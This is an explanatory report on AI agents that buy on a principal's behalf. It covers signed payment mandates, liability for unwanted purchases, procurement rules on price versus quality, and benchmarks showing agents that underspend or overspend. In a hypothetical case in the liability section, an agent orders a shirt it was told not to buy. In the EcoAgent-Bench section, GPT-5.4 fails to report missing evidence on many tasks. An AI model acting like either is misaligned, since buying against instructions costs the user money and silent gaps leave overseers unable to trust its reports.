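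AI agents may also know little about the people they work for. Section 2.02 allows for this because its test is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand. An assistant who has worked somewhere for ten years can place "the usual coffee order" without asking what it means, but one on the first day should ask. The same test gives an agent who knows less about the principal less authority to act without asking.

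This reply works only if the agent recognises what it doesn't know. The agents that undershot budgets worded as "around" an amount in the JD.com tests may not have done so. An agent that knows its principal poorly should explain how it has understood the request before it makes a large or nonrefundable purchase. This takes some of the principal's time, but returning a wrong purchase does too.

### What a signed payment record can prove

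Google has developed a way to record how much authority a user has given an agent. It announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of someone who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. If the user won't be there to approve the final order, the process works roughly as follows:

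1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this, perhaps with a fingerprint, on a screen that runs on ordinary software and not a language model.
2. The user signs two "open mandates", which are digital records of the conditions for the purchase. One covers the goods. The other covers the payment, including the budget and which cards the agent may use.
3. When the agent finds tickets, the seller signs a description of the exact order. The agent then signs "closed mandates" that are cryptographically tied to that order.
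4. The seller checks the order against the user's conditions for the goods, and the provider of the payment details checks the payment against the user's conditions for payment.
5. Signed receipts record whether the order and the payment went through.

If the user is present, they can approve the exact order and payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also bars the agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, so it can't use one permission to place several orders.

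These records are useful for disputes about limits. If the cap was $1,000 and the agent paid $1,100, anyone with access to the mandates can see the breach, and the automatic checks should have stopped the payment. The records are less useful for disputes about judgement, because software must be able to test every condition. "Close to the main stage" might become "rows 1 to 20". If the agent then buys seats in row 19 behind a pillar, the order meets every condition the user signed.

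An agent can also pass the same checks while spending too little. If it buys two seats in row 20 for $90 each when seats in row 3 cost $180 each, the order meets every condition, even if the user would happily have paid $360 for the better pair.

Wagman points out that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. Stone (2026) makes a similar distinction in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for resolving disputes between AI agents. Cryptographic proof can show that an agent took certain actions, but whether those actions met the principal's instructions must be judged separately. AP2 doesn't provide that judgement. Its specification describes how to check the records but leaves others to resolve disputes.

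Some purchases may also happen without a record that connects them to the task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to the retailer's site that the user had approved weeks earlier. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the different companies' systems.

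### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

US payment rules mainly protect people from payments they didn't authorise. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a customer who gives the bank adequate notice typically loses no more than $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card. Card networks often reduce this to zero. The bank covers the rest at first, but it can pass the loss to the seller by reversing the payment (a chargeback), unless the seller has enough evidence that the customer authorised it.

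Signed mandates could provide that evidence. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for UCP, a related shopping protocol, states that the checkout mandate "protects business". A valid mandate should make it easier for a seller to defeat a chargeback, which could leave the user bearing more of the cost of an agent's poor judgement. The mandate would also help a user whose agent exceeded a signed limit.

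When an agent exceeds its instructions without any such record, the user's liability may depend on the type of card. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. Under the federal rules for debit cards, a cardholder who gives the card to another person is generally liable for that person's payments, even those that exceed the permission given, until the cardholder tells the bank to stop accepting them. For credit cards, liability depends on whether the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Neither rule was written for AI agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have yet to apply agency principles to them. If a court treated the agent as a tool, it might conclude that the user made the payment personally.

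The user's position is weaker still when the agent stays within its limits but chooses badly. Wagman describes an agent that has a $5,000 budget for a family holiday and books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, so there may be no fraud to report and no seller at fault. Unless a seller agrees to a refund, the family will probably bear the loss.

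Banks have begun to tell customers who is responsible for what AI agents do with their money. Wells Fargo, for example, has notified customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using an agent to giving someone else a credit card, and reports that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases in November 2026.

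Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases agency law on the idea that people who choose to act through agents shouldn't escape the consequences of that choice, which supports leaving the loss with users. A user who gives an agent a vague instruction and a large budget has some control over what goes wrong, but can't retrain a model that ignores "do not buy". At the panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

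Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the shirt, that is probably the agent's provider, which had the instruction and could have blocked the order. For the flights, the answer depends on whether the user gave the right dates. The card industry took a similar approach when it made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Until someone sets such a rule for AI agents, users can limit their potential losses. Kiplinger reports one security executive's advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance.

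## How public procurement weighs price against quality

A small balance limits how much an agent can lose, but doesn't help it choose between a cheap offer and a good one. Governments have detailed rules for that choice because their officials spend taxpayers' money and losing bidders may challenge a decision. Public procurement, the purchase of goods and services by governments from private suppliers, accounts for around 15% of GDP in most economies, according to *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti and Spagnolo, 2022).

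### Three bids for a cleaning contract

Suppose a city wants a company to clean its offices for a year. Three bids meet its minimum requirements, and city staff score each bid's quality out of 100.

| Bid | Price | Quality score | Price score | Total (40% price, 60% quality) | Total (70% price, 30% quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80,000 | 60 | 100 | 76 | 88 |
| B | $100,000 | 85 | 80 | 83 | 81.5 |
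| C | $125,000 | 90 | 64 | 79.6 | 71.8 |

The simplest rule, which US officials call "lowest price technically acceptable", is to reject any bid that fails the minimum requirements and accept the cheapest of the rest. Under this rule, Bid A wins, and the extra quality of B and C doesn't affect the result.

A scored trade-off counts both price and quality. One common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionately fewer, so B gets 80 ($80,000 divided by $100,000). The city then takes a weighted average of the two scores. B wins if quality counts for 60%, but A wins if price counts for 70%.

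Buyers have to set the weights for price and quality before they see the bids, because otherwise they could choose weights that suit a favourite supplier. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, the winner is the "most advantageous tender", which is the bid that meets the buyer's requirements and best satisfies the award criteria. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* uses an older phrase, "most economically advantageous tender". Its Article 67 requires buyers to identify this tender by price or cost, and allows them to include quality. An AI agent would also benefit from settling what matters to its principal before it reads any product pages, since sellers write those pages to make their own strengths look important.

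US federal buyers can weigh price against quality without a formula. Under *Subpart 15.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, they announce whether the other factors together matter more than price, about the same or less. They can then accept a higher price if the benefits justify it, but must record their reasons. In the cleaning example, B costs $20,000 more than A and scores 25 points higher, or $800 a point. C costs $25,000 more than B and scores only five points higher, or $5,000 a point. An official could reasonably pay for the first improvement and refuse the second. An agent comparing three laptops can do the same by checking what each increase in price would add.

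The US government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Agencies adopted new text through temporary departures from the old rules, and the formal rulemaking began in June 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that four of the 12 planned proposed rules have been issued so far. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), wants officials to be judged less on paperwork and more on how quickly agencies get what they need.

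*Decoding a Revolution* (Panichelli, 2026) explains that the new text keeps both old approaches and adds two. One is a phased purchase, which narrows the field in stages. *FAR Overhaul*, the official text, calls the other "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". Under that approach, C would win the cleaning contract, provided $125,000 was a fair price for what it offered. This is close to what people mean when they ask for "the best one, as long as the price is reasonable". The drawback is that the buyer doesn't have to consider whether the last five points are worth $25,000.

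### When the lowest price is the right rule

The US Department of Defense lets its buyers use the lowest-price rule only if they can describe the minimum requirements clearly and completely, and if anything better would have little or no extra value. The lowest price must also reflect the full cost of owning the product. Printer paper of a stated size and weight would usually meet these conditions, as would generic allergy tablets if the principal can take them.

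The codified FAR, which SamSearch (2026) reproduces, tells civilian agencies to avoid the rule where they can for information technology, cybersecurity, health care and protective equipment. In these purchases, the difference between adequate and good can matter a great deal, and the buyer may discover it only when something fails. Mondaq's *Procurement Act 2023*, written by lawyers, expects UK and EU buyers to use price alone only for the most straightforward contracts, probably of fairly low value.

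The lowest-price rule also gives no weight to requirements the buyer forgets to state. Suppose a principal asks for the cheapest two-metre USB-C cable and forgets to mention that it has to charge a laptop. The cheapest cable may be too weak, whereas a scored comparison might have given some credit to a more powerful one. An agent told to buy "the cheapest" therefore still has to work out what would be acceptable, and the principal's other equipment may be a better guide than the request.

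### Whole-life cost

Whole-life cost is the price plus the later costs of use, repair, failure and replacement. Article 68 of the EU directive calls this life-cycle costing and includes energy use, maintenance and disposal. Public buyers can also count environmental damage if they can put a verifiable monetary value on it.

Suppose an office is choosing between two printers. Printer A costs $100 plus 8 cents a page, while printer B costs $250 plus 3 cents a page.

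| Pages printed | Printer A | Printer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $180 | $280 |
| 3,000 | $340 | $340 |
| 5,000 | $500 | $400 |

Printer B costs $150 more to buy than Printer A but saves 5 cents per page, so the two cost the same overall at 3,000 pages. At 5,000 pages, choosing A for its lower purchase price costs the office $100 more overall.

The agent may not know how much the office will print. If 1,000 and 6,000 pages are equally likely, the average is 3,500, and B is cheaper by $25 on average. But B also has to last long enough to make up for its higher price. If it breaks after 2,000 pages, the office has paid $310 for printing that would have cost $260 on A. The agent can improve both estimates if it finds the office's past paper orders and some reliable reviews, although $25 doesn't justify a long search.

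Whole-life cost can be hard to see when different people pay different parts of it. If one department buys the printers and another buys the ink, the first department saves $150 by choosing A and never sees the ink bill. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it is told only about its own purchasing budget. The agent should count the ink because the same organisation pays for both.

If the principal has capped the price at $200, the agent has to ask before buying B, but it can point out that another $50 would save about $100 over 5,000 pages.

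### Bids that look too low

A very low bid can distort a scored comparison even when it loses. Suppose a fourth company offers to clean the city's offices for $30,000 and scores 30 for quality. As the cheapest bid, it gets 100 points for price, and the other price scores fall to 37.5 for A, 30 for B and 24 for C. With price weighted at 40%, the new totals are 58 for the fourth company, 51 for A, 63 for B and 63.6 for C. The winner changes from B to C, and the city pays $25,000 more.

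An unusually low bid may come from a company that has misunderstood the work, or one that plans to cut corners or raise the price later. It may also be sound. *Procurement in a nutshell*, a guide by the law firm Ward Hadaway, lists efficient methods, good supplier rates and a better understanding of the work among the possible reasons for a low price.

European and British law therefore give the bidder a chance to explain. Article 69 of the EU directive requires buyers to ask for an explanation whenever a bid appears abnormally low. Under the UK Act, a buyer that wants to disregard such a bid must first notify the supplier and let it show that it can do the work for that price. If the supplier succeeds, the buyer may not reject the bid for its low price.

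Online shops rarely offer an agent this kind of exchange, but the agent can look for the explanation itself. If a laptop that normally costs $700 is listed at $200, it may be refurbished or come without a charger, or the listing may be a fake from a seller with no history. If the agent finds a good reason for the price, such as a clearance sale by the manufacturer, the laptop may be a bargain. If it decides that the listing is fake, the agent should remove it before comparing the rest, because the false price would make a $700 laptop look overpriced.

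### Budgets that expire

US departments usually lose money they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, nearly five times the average for other weeks.

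Officials may have planned year-end purchases months earlier, so a rush doesn't prove waste. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at ratings of 686 major information technology projects, worth $130 billion. The ratings combined cost and schedule scores with an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published paper, puts the increase at 2.3 times or more.

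Large projects account for much of the gap. By number, 10.6% of projects from the last week fell into the two lowest of five rating bands, against 5.7% of the others. Weighted by spending, the figures were 48.7% and 8.6%. The result also depends on the information officers' judgement, because cost and schedule scores didn't differ significantly. Those two scores are less informative, though, because managers can reset missed milestones.

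Liebman and Mahoney also tested whether ratings fell because the least capable staff leave their contracts until last. The fall was about as large when they compared projects from the same contracting office, although they could identify the office for only 38% of the spending.

One explanation for the year-end rush is that an agency doesn't know what it will need later, so it holds back money it could have spent well in the spring. If no emergency comes, it spends the reserve in September on whatever is available. The same budget can therefore lead an agency to underspend early in the year and overspend at the end.

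The Department of Justice provides a small test of letting agencies keep unspent money, because it can carry some forward for information technology (IT). It committed only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. Its project ratings didn't fall in that week, but only one of its 15 rated projects began then. In a simulation, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that full carry-over would let Congress cut an agency's budget by 13% without reducing the value of what it buys. The benefit disappears if Congress deducts an agency's savings from its next budget, because the agency then has no reason to save.

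AI agents don't worry about next year's budget unless someone gives them a reason to, but they can still misjudge what an expiring balance is worth. The right choice depends on where unspent money goes. Suppose an agent has $400 of computing credits left on the last day of the month. If the credits are prepaid and can't be refunded or carried over, it makes sense to use them on a test worth $50 to the principal, as long as the test costs nothing else. If the $400 would go back to the principal's bank account, spending it all on that test wastes $350. An agent may also spend too little at the start of the month in case it runs out later. Telling it that it can ask for more, or keep what it saves for later tasks, would make both mistakes less likely.

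### Waste without corruption

Some public buyers pay more than others for the same thing throughout the year. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) studied whether corruption or inefficiency was to blame. They call waste active if it benefits the official, as when a supplier pays a bribe, and passive if it benefits nobody in the office, which can come from red tape or a lack of skill.

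Bandiera and colleagues studied 6,068 purchases of 21 ordinary goods by 208 Italian public bodies. Consip, a central purchasing agency that Italy set up in 2000, negotiated deals that other public bodies could use. An official who took bribes from a supplier would want to avoid Consip, whereas one who was just bad at finding low prices would have good reason to use it. Bodies that had been paying high prices were more likely to switch to Consip's deals, and from this pattern the researchers estimated that 83% of the waste was passive. In an earlier version of the study, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) found that central government bodies paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies.

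The 83% figure depends on the assumption that public bodies chose whether to use Consip. Lotti and Spagnolo point out that central government bodies formally had to use it from 2000 to 2002, so their greater use of it may partly reflect that rule. In practice, they could buy elsewhere by saying that Consip's products didn't meet their needs.

Lotti and Spagnolo also found that Consip helped bodies that didn't buy from it, which paid 17.7% less on average after it entered a market. Their prices stayed lower even when Consip had no active deal that they could threaten to use instead, which suggests that the savings came from knowing the price Consip had obtained. Less competent buyers gained most, mainly on complex goods such as laptops and projectors.

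This part of the evidence applies fairly directly to AI agents because it concerns what a buyer knows. An agent can't accept a holiday as a bribe, although its developer might take a commission. But it can easily overpay for a projector if it doesn't know what projectors cost. A reference price helps only if it is for the same thing. When Lotti and Spagnolo allowed for Consip's effect on other buyers, their estimate of the direct saving from using Consip rose from 28% to 46.8%. When they also accounted for brands, the estimate fell to 29%. An agent that compares a cheap brand with a better one may likewise report a saving that is really a difference in quality.

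### More freedom for buyers in Pakistan

If most waste comes from inefficiency, rules meant to prevent corruption may increase it. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat tested this in a field experiment with about 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, which they summarise in VoxDev's *Autonomy*. Normally, government auditors had to approve a purchase before the supplier could be paid. The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. The first got more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents that auditors could demand. The second could earn bonuses for good value, the third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

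Giving procurement officers more autonomy, without bonuses, reduced prices by about 9% and didn't reduce quality. The effect was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect on average and worked mainly where auditors didn't cause delays. A bonus for finding better prices does little if the officer can't get payments approved, and suppliers may charge more if they expect to wait months for their money.

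The researchers conclude that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommend more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. That advice suits officers who know how to buy well but are held back by the approval process. It is a weaker argument for giving AI agents more freedom, because an agent's mistakes may come from a misread request or a missing fact, which faster payment would not fix. Expecting an audit may also make a purchasing officer more careful, because a bad result could damage their career. An AI agent has no career to protect, so an audit improves its later purchases only if someone uses the findings to change its instructions, limits or training.

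The cost of delay does apply to AI agents too. If an agent finds a $180 train ticket at noon and its principal doesn't approve it until six, the fare may have risen to $240. The principal then pays $60 more, even though checking the purchase might have taken only ten seconds.

### Approval thresholds and separate approvers

Organisations often let staff make small purchases on their own but require approval above a threshold. For example, purchases over $500 might need a team leader's approval, and those over $10,000 a finance director's.

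A rough calculation can show the price above which a purchase should need approval. Suppose an approval takes $15 of a manager's time, 2% of purchases are mistakes that waste the whole price, and the manager catches every mistake. Checking a $100 purchase then prevents an average loss of $2, which isn't worth $15, while checking a $2,000 purchase prevents an average loss of $40. The break-even price is $750 ($15 divided by 0.02). It rises to $1,500 if the manager catches only half the mistakes, and falls to $250 if 6% of purchases are mistakes and the manager catches them all. If a return recovers 90% of the price, the original $750 becomes $7,500, so an AI agent could have a higher threshold for refundable goods than for nonrefundable flights.

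Thresholds also change how people buy. A former purchasing officer on the US West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney about a call that came at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller asked whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left. In the contract data, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts below $100,000, which faced lighter oversight, rose by 75% on the last day. Larger contracts showed no such rise. Small contracts are also quicker to arrange, so avoiding oversight may not fully explain the rise. Lotti and Spagnolo cite more direct evidence from Italy, where research showed that public bodies changed the size and timing of purchases to avoid a later requirement to buy centrally.

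An AI agent could get around a spending threshold without trying to. If it buys ten $400 desks for a new office separately, as it finds good ones, each order falls under a $500 limit even though the total is $4,000. A limit on total spending per task, seller or month prevents this.

For larger purchases, many organisations also separate the buyer from the approver, and may ask a third person to confirm that the goods arrived. Someone who can both choose a supplier and approve its invoice could pay a company that doesn't exist. When the roles are separate, two people usually have to cooperate to commit that fraud. The approver can also catch honest mistakes if the request includes details beyond a plausible total. A separate AI system can do some of this checking, as Sentinel does for Muse.

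Under the FAR, officials have to explain why a more expensive bid was worth the extra money, and civilian agencies also have to justify using the lowest-price rule. An agent asking for approval could do something similar in two lines, one giving the best cheaper option and why it was rejected, and the other giving the best option that costs more and why it wasn't worth the difference. For the office that prints 5,000 pages, a request to buy printer A would then have to mention printer B, and the manager would see that choosing the cheaper printer would cost the office an extra $100.

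## AI agents that spend too little

An office that saves $150 by choosing printer A and then pays $250 more for ink to print 5,000 pages has made a false economy, a saving that costs the principal more in the end. For most of what AI agents buy, spending too little is more likely to lead to failure, delay or rework than to higher supply costs.

Suppose an agent is booking a train journey. The direct train costs $85, and a route with a tight connection costs $60. A traveller who misses the connection has to buy another ticket for $180. If the chance of missing it is 20%, the cheaper route saves $25 but adds an expected cost of $36, so it is a false economy. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is only $9, and the cheaper route is worth taking. Even if the traveller then misses the connection, the agent chose well given what it knew. If the agent had a spending cap of $70, it would not be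 allowed to buy the direct ticket and should point out the risk of the cheaper route instead.

Starting with a cheap option usually saves money if the agent can tell when the option has failed. Suppose a quick search costs 40 cents and a thorough one costs $2.60. An agent that starts with the quick search pays 40 cents every time, plus $2.60 whenever that search fails. This is cheaper on average than starting with the thorough search if the quick one works more than about 15% of the time (0.40 divided by 2.60). The agent spends too little if it stops after a failed quick search when the answer is worth more than $2.60. Moving on to a more expensive tool, a stronger model or a human is called escalation.

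### A test with a price on every action

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested whether agents escalate when they should. The researchers work at the software company Atlassian. Their 304 tasks come with a budget and a list of priced actions, in abstract units. These are the main ones:

| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Search local documents | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search more widely on the web | 70 |
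| Run a deep-research tool, which does its own series of searches | 260 |
| Call a human | 520 |

In 115 of the tasks, the agent needs deep research. The researchers moved part of the evidence to a source that only the deep-research tool could reach, then checked that a cheap search failed. In another 72 tasks, ordinary search results already contain the answer, so deep research would be a waste. A further 107 tasks supply all the evidence and test whether the agent picks a cheap model or one that costs eight times as much. The last ten contain questions with a false premise, and the agent should look at the evidence and report that it doesn't support an answer.

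The paper defines the utility of an agent's work on a task as follows:

- *R* − λ*C* if the answer is correct and the cost is within the budget
- −λ*C* if the answer is wrong and the cost is within the budget
- −∞ if the cost exceeds the budget

*R* is the value of a correct answer, *C* is the total cost of the agent's actions, and λ (lambda) is the weight on each unit of cost.

Two of the tasks show why an agent can't succeed by taking the same approach to every task. One has a budget of 480 units and asks which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The answer, Marvel, isn't in the local documents. A scripted agent that only made searches requiring few units spent 82 and gave up, while one that always used deep research spent 322 and answered correctly. The other task has a budget of 90 and asks who introduced a 14th-century notation system. The first agent found the answer, John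 Kukuzelis, for 82 units. The second found it too, but spent 364, about four times the budget.

Under the formula, giving up on the Marvel question after 82 units is worth −82λ, and answering it for 322 is worth *R* − 322λ, so deep research is better if a correct answer is worth more than 240 units. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worse than either script. It spent 228 units on local and web searches, then gave up with 252 left, 8 too few for deep research.

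An average over all the tasks would hide habits like these. The script that always bought deep research succeeded on 76.3% of tasks, because most of them were in groups that tended to reward spending, but on only 12% of the tasks that rewarded saving. Wu and colleagues therefore also score each agent by its worse result on two groups of tasks. The "pay more" group has 222 tasks, although the cheap option is enough for 53 of them, and the "save" group has 82.

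### Low spending and expensive successes

Three models worked directly with the priced tools. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered correctly, looked at the relevant evidence and stayed within the budget. The last column shows each model's mean cost divided by its success rate.

| Model | "Pay more" tasks | "Save" tasks | All tasks | Mean cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
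| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 207 | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 97 | about 2,500 |

GPT-5.4 spent the least per task but the most per success. It never bought deep research on the 115 tasks that required it. It abstained on 45 of them, reporting that it had too little evidence, but did not report this lack of evidence on the other 70.

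Raising the budget barely increased GPT-5.4's use of deep research. Wu and colleagues ran the same 115 tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. The route through deep research required about 322 units, so the two larger budgets covered it. GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of the tasks with the smallest budget, one with the middle budget and three with the largest, or less than 3%. Between 64% and 79% of its attempts used no tools, although a search required only 18 units.

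GPT-5.4 also spent too little on questions that a cheap search could answer. With a budget of 90 units, it used 34 on average, and in the main test it answered only 25% of these questions correctly, even under lenient marking. Answering from memory to avoid even a small search fee can be a false economy.

The other two models spent too much. On the cheap-search tasks, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. When the budget for these tasks rose from 90 to 480, Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, although the answer was already in the ordinary search results. Despite its heavy spending, Gemini abstained on 59% of the 294 answerable tasks, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4.

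Coding agents did much better in a separate part of the study. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, succeeded on 54% of the "pay more" tasks and 96% of the "save" tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 got 50% and 74%. But these agents worked with files under a different price list, and the researchers couldn't recover which priced actions the agents chose. The scores measure correct answers, so they don't show that the agents spent more wisely.

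### What the benchmark counts as failure

The prices in EcoAgent-Bench are abstract, and a real deep-research tool may cost more or less relative to a search. The researchers tested whether this matters by randomly setting each price between half and double its original value. In 50,000 trials for each type of task, the cost order of the intended and contrasting routes never changed. That supports the ranking of the actions but doesn't show how many dollars an agent would waste. The main results also come from one attempt per task with one prompt, and ten false-premise tasks are too few to show much about when agents stop.

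The infinite penalty for exceeding the budget makes sense as a rule about what the agent is authorized to spend, but less sense as a measure of the principal's loss. On the cheap-search tasks, the cheap script used 82 of the 90 units, so one more 18-unit search would have exceeded the budget. If that search had led to a correct answer, the principal would have lost 10 units to the overrun, which the formula treats as worse than any number of wrong answers. An agent that followed the formula exactly would do nothing if every action carried even a tiny risk of exceeding the budget.

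The formula also doesn't reward an agent for asking for more. An agent that stops at its budget limit and explains what it could do with another 20 units scores the same as one that spends the same amount and guesses wrong. Calling a human uses 520 units, more than the whole budget for the Marvel question. These limits affect the overspending results most. On the deep-research tasks, the principal had already authorised enough money, so GPT-5.4 didn't need to ask for more.

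### The cheaper invoice reader

Using a cheaper model for one part of an AI system can increase the computation the whole system uses. Teo, in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. The researchers built a system in which one model reads each document and an agent investigates any errors. To save money, they used a cheaper model to read the documents but kept the premium agent. Computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the agent had to clean up messier text before it could start on the errors.

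Whether that change loses money depends on what each part costs. If the agent's computation normally costs 10 cents per invoice, a 68% increase adds 6.8 cents. If the new reader is 4 cents cheaper per invoice, the company then spends 2.8 cents more overall. If it is 9 cents cheaper, the company saves 2.2 cents. Someone who looked only at the reader's price would see a saving in both cases.

The same test doesn't support buying the premium version of every component. The premium agent with a premium reader resolved 91% of the 44 test invoices without human help, while a budget setup resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure involved spotting duplicate invoices, where the premium model hedged on borderline matches. The best and worst setups differed by only four invoices, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test. The extra computation is less likely to be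 due to chance, since Teo can trace it to the work of cleaning up the text.

### Do shopping agents care too much about price?

An agent can react strongly to prices without being too frugal. Price sensitivity is how much its choices change when a price changes, while excess frugality is a habit of underspending. Most experiments on shopping agents measure only price sensitivity.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They showed three models pages of eight products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, labels and positions. For a product with a small market share, a 1% price rise reduced the chance of a sale by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers.

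The models would also accept much higher prices for slightly better ratings. The researchers' statistical model gives GPT-4.1 a weight of 8.3 on each rating point and −1.612 on the logarithm of price. A rating increase of 0.1 therefore offsets a price increase of 67%, since e^(0.1 × 8.3 / 1.612) is about 1.67. If a lamp rated 4.4 stars costs $30, GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to choose an otherwise identical one rated 4.5 at about $50. The same improvement was worth about a third more to Claude Sonnet 4 and a quarter more to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

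In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models pairs of products and found that a higher rating usually moved choices more than a lower price did. When the ratings were equal, price often nearly decided the choice, and being cheaper made Llama 4 Maverick 93 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Choosing the cheaper product is sensible if both are equally good, but two kettles with the same rating may differ in how long they last, and an agent that judges quality only by ratings will miss that difference.

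Two studies from 2026 also found that agents lean towards quality. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Five mostly picked whichever hotel came first, so their choices showed no usable preferences. The other models' average spending ranged from $247 to $393 a night on the same tasks. Kireyev estimated that, at a typical rate of $250 a night, 20 of the models would pay between $68 and $1,071 for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, with a median of $269. Published studies of human travellers put the value of a point at no more than about $61.

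GPT-5.4, which spent so little in EcoAgent-Bench, also booked the cheapest hotels on average, but it still valued a review point at $107, well above the human range. This comparison with people is rough, because the human studies used different methods and nobody has yet given people the same hotel choices. The dollar figures also depend on the prompt. One small model's value for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned before answering.

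*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The models tended to choose the premium version when the request was neutral, but chose it much less often when the request described a routine replacement or an ordinary, practical purchase. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose premium when the request suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it described a routine or practical purchase. An agent that responds this way could make a false economy if its principal describes a purchase as routine but needs the product to last, as with a replacement smoke alarm.

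The agents in these experiments were sensitive to price, and in several cases were willing to pay too much for ratings. The experiments don't show that agents are generally too frugal. A test for that would have to include later costs. For example, researchers could offer agents a $40 drill with a 30% chance of failing in the first year and a $60 drill with a 5% chance, and tell them that a failure would cost the user $150. The expected totals are $85 and $67.50, so an agent that chose the $40 drill would be too frugal.

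### Why an agent might hold back

An agent could spend too little for several reasons. It may treat a spending cap as a goal, react to a visible price without knowing what the purchase is worth, or judge quality by the few things a seller has measured. Its training may also have taught it to save money or to stop early. The evidence that agents overlook unmeasured quality is strongest in shopping, while GPT-5.4's failure to buy research looks more like stopping too soon.

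Agents may spend too little because they treat staying under a cap as a goal. Raising the cap hardly increased GPT-5.4's spending on research, which suggests that it wasn't holding back for this reason. On the cheap-search tasks, though, all three models spent more as the budget grew, so the size of a budget can affect effort even where it shouldn't. The low spending on "around N" budgets in the JD.com tests also fits this explanation.

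Wording about money can affect an agent's choices more than a number does. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user was "on a tight budget", the models chose mostly by price and gave much less weight to ratings. Favoring low prices for such a user is right up to a point, but someone on a tight budget may be least able to afford to replace a cheap pair of shoes after two months.

Some developers intend a cap to shape how an agent works. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows Claude a countdown of its remaining tokens, so that it can prioritise its work and finish with a summary before the budget runs out. This saves the principal money, but the principal needs to know if the agent skipped a check to stay within the budget.

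**Visible prices.** An agent told that something is expensive may avoid using it even when it needs to. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on easy tasks, which they could mostly solve alone, and hard ones that needed a tool. By default the models used tools too often. Telling them tools were "expensive, use sparingly" reduced needed calls along with unnecessary ones. For each call per task that Qwen3-4B cut, its accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost almost no accuracy.

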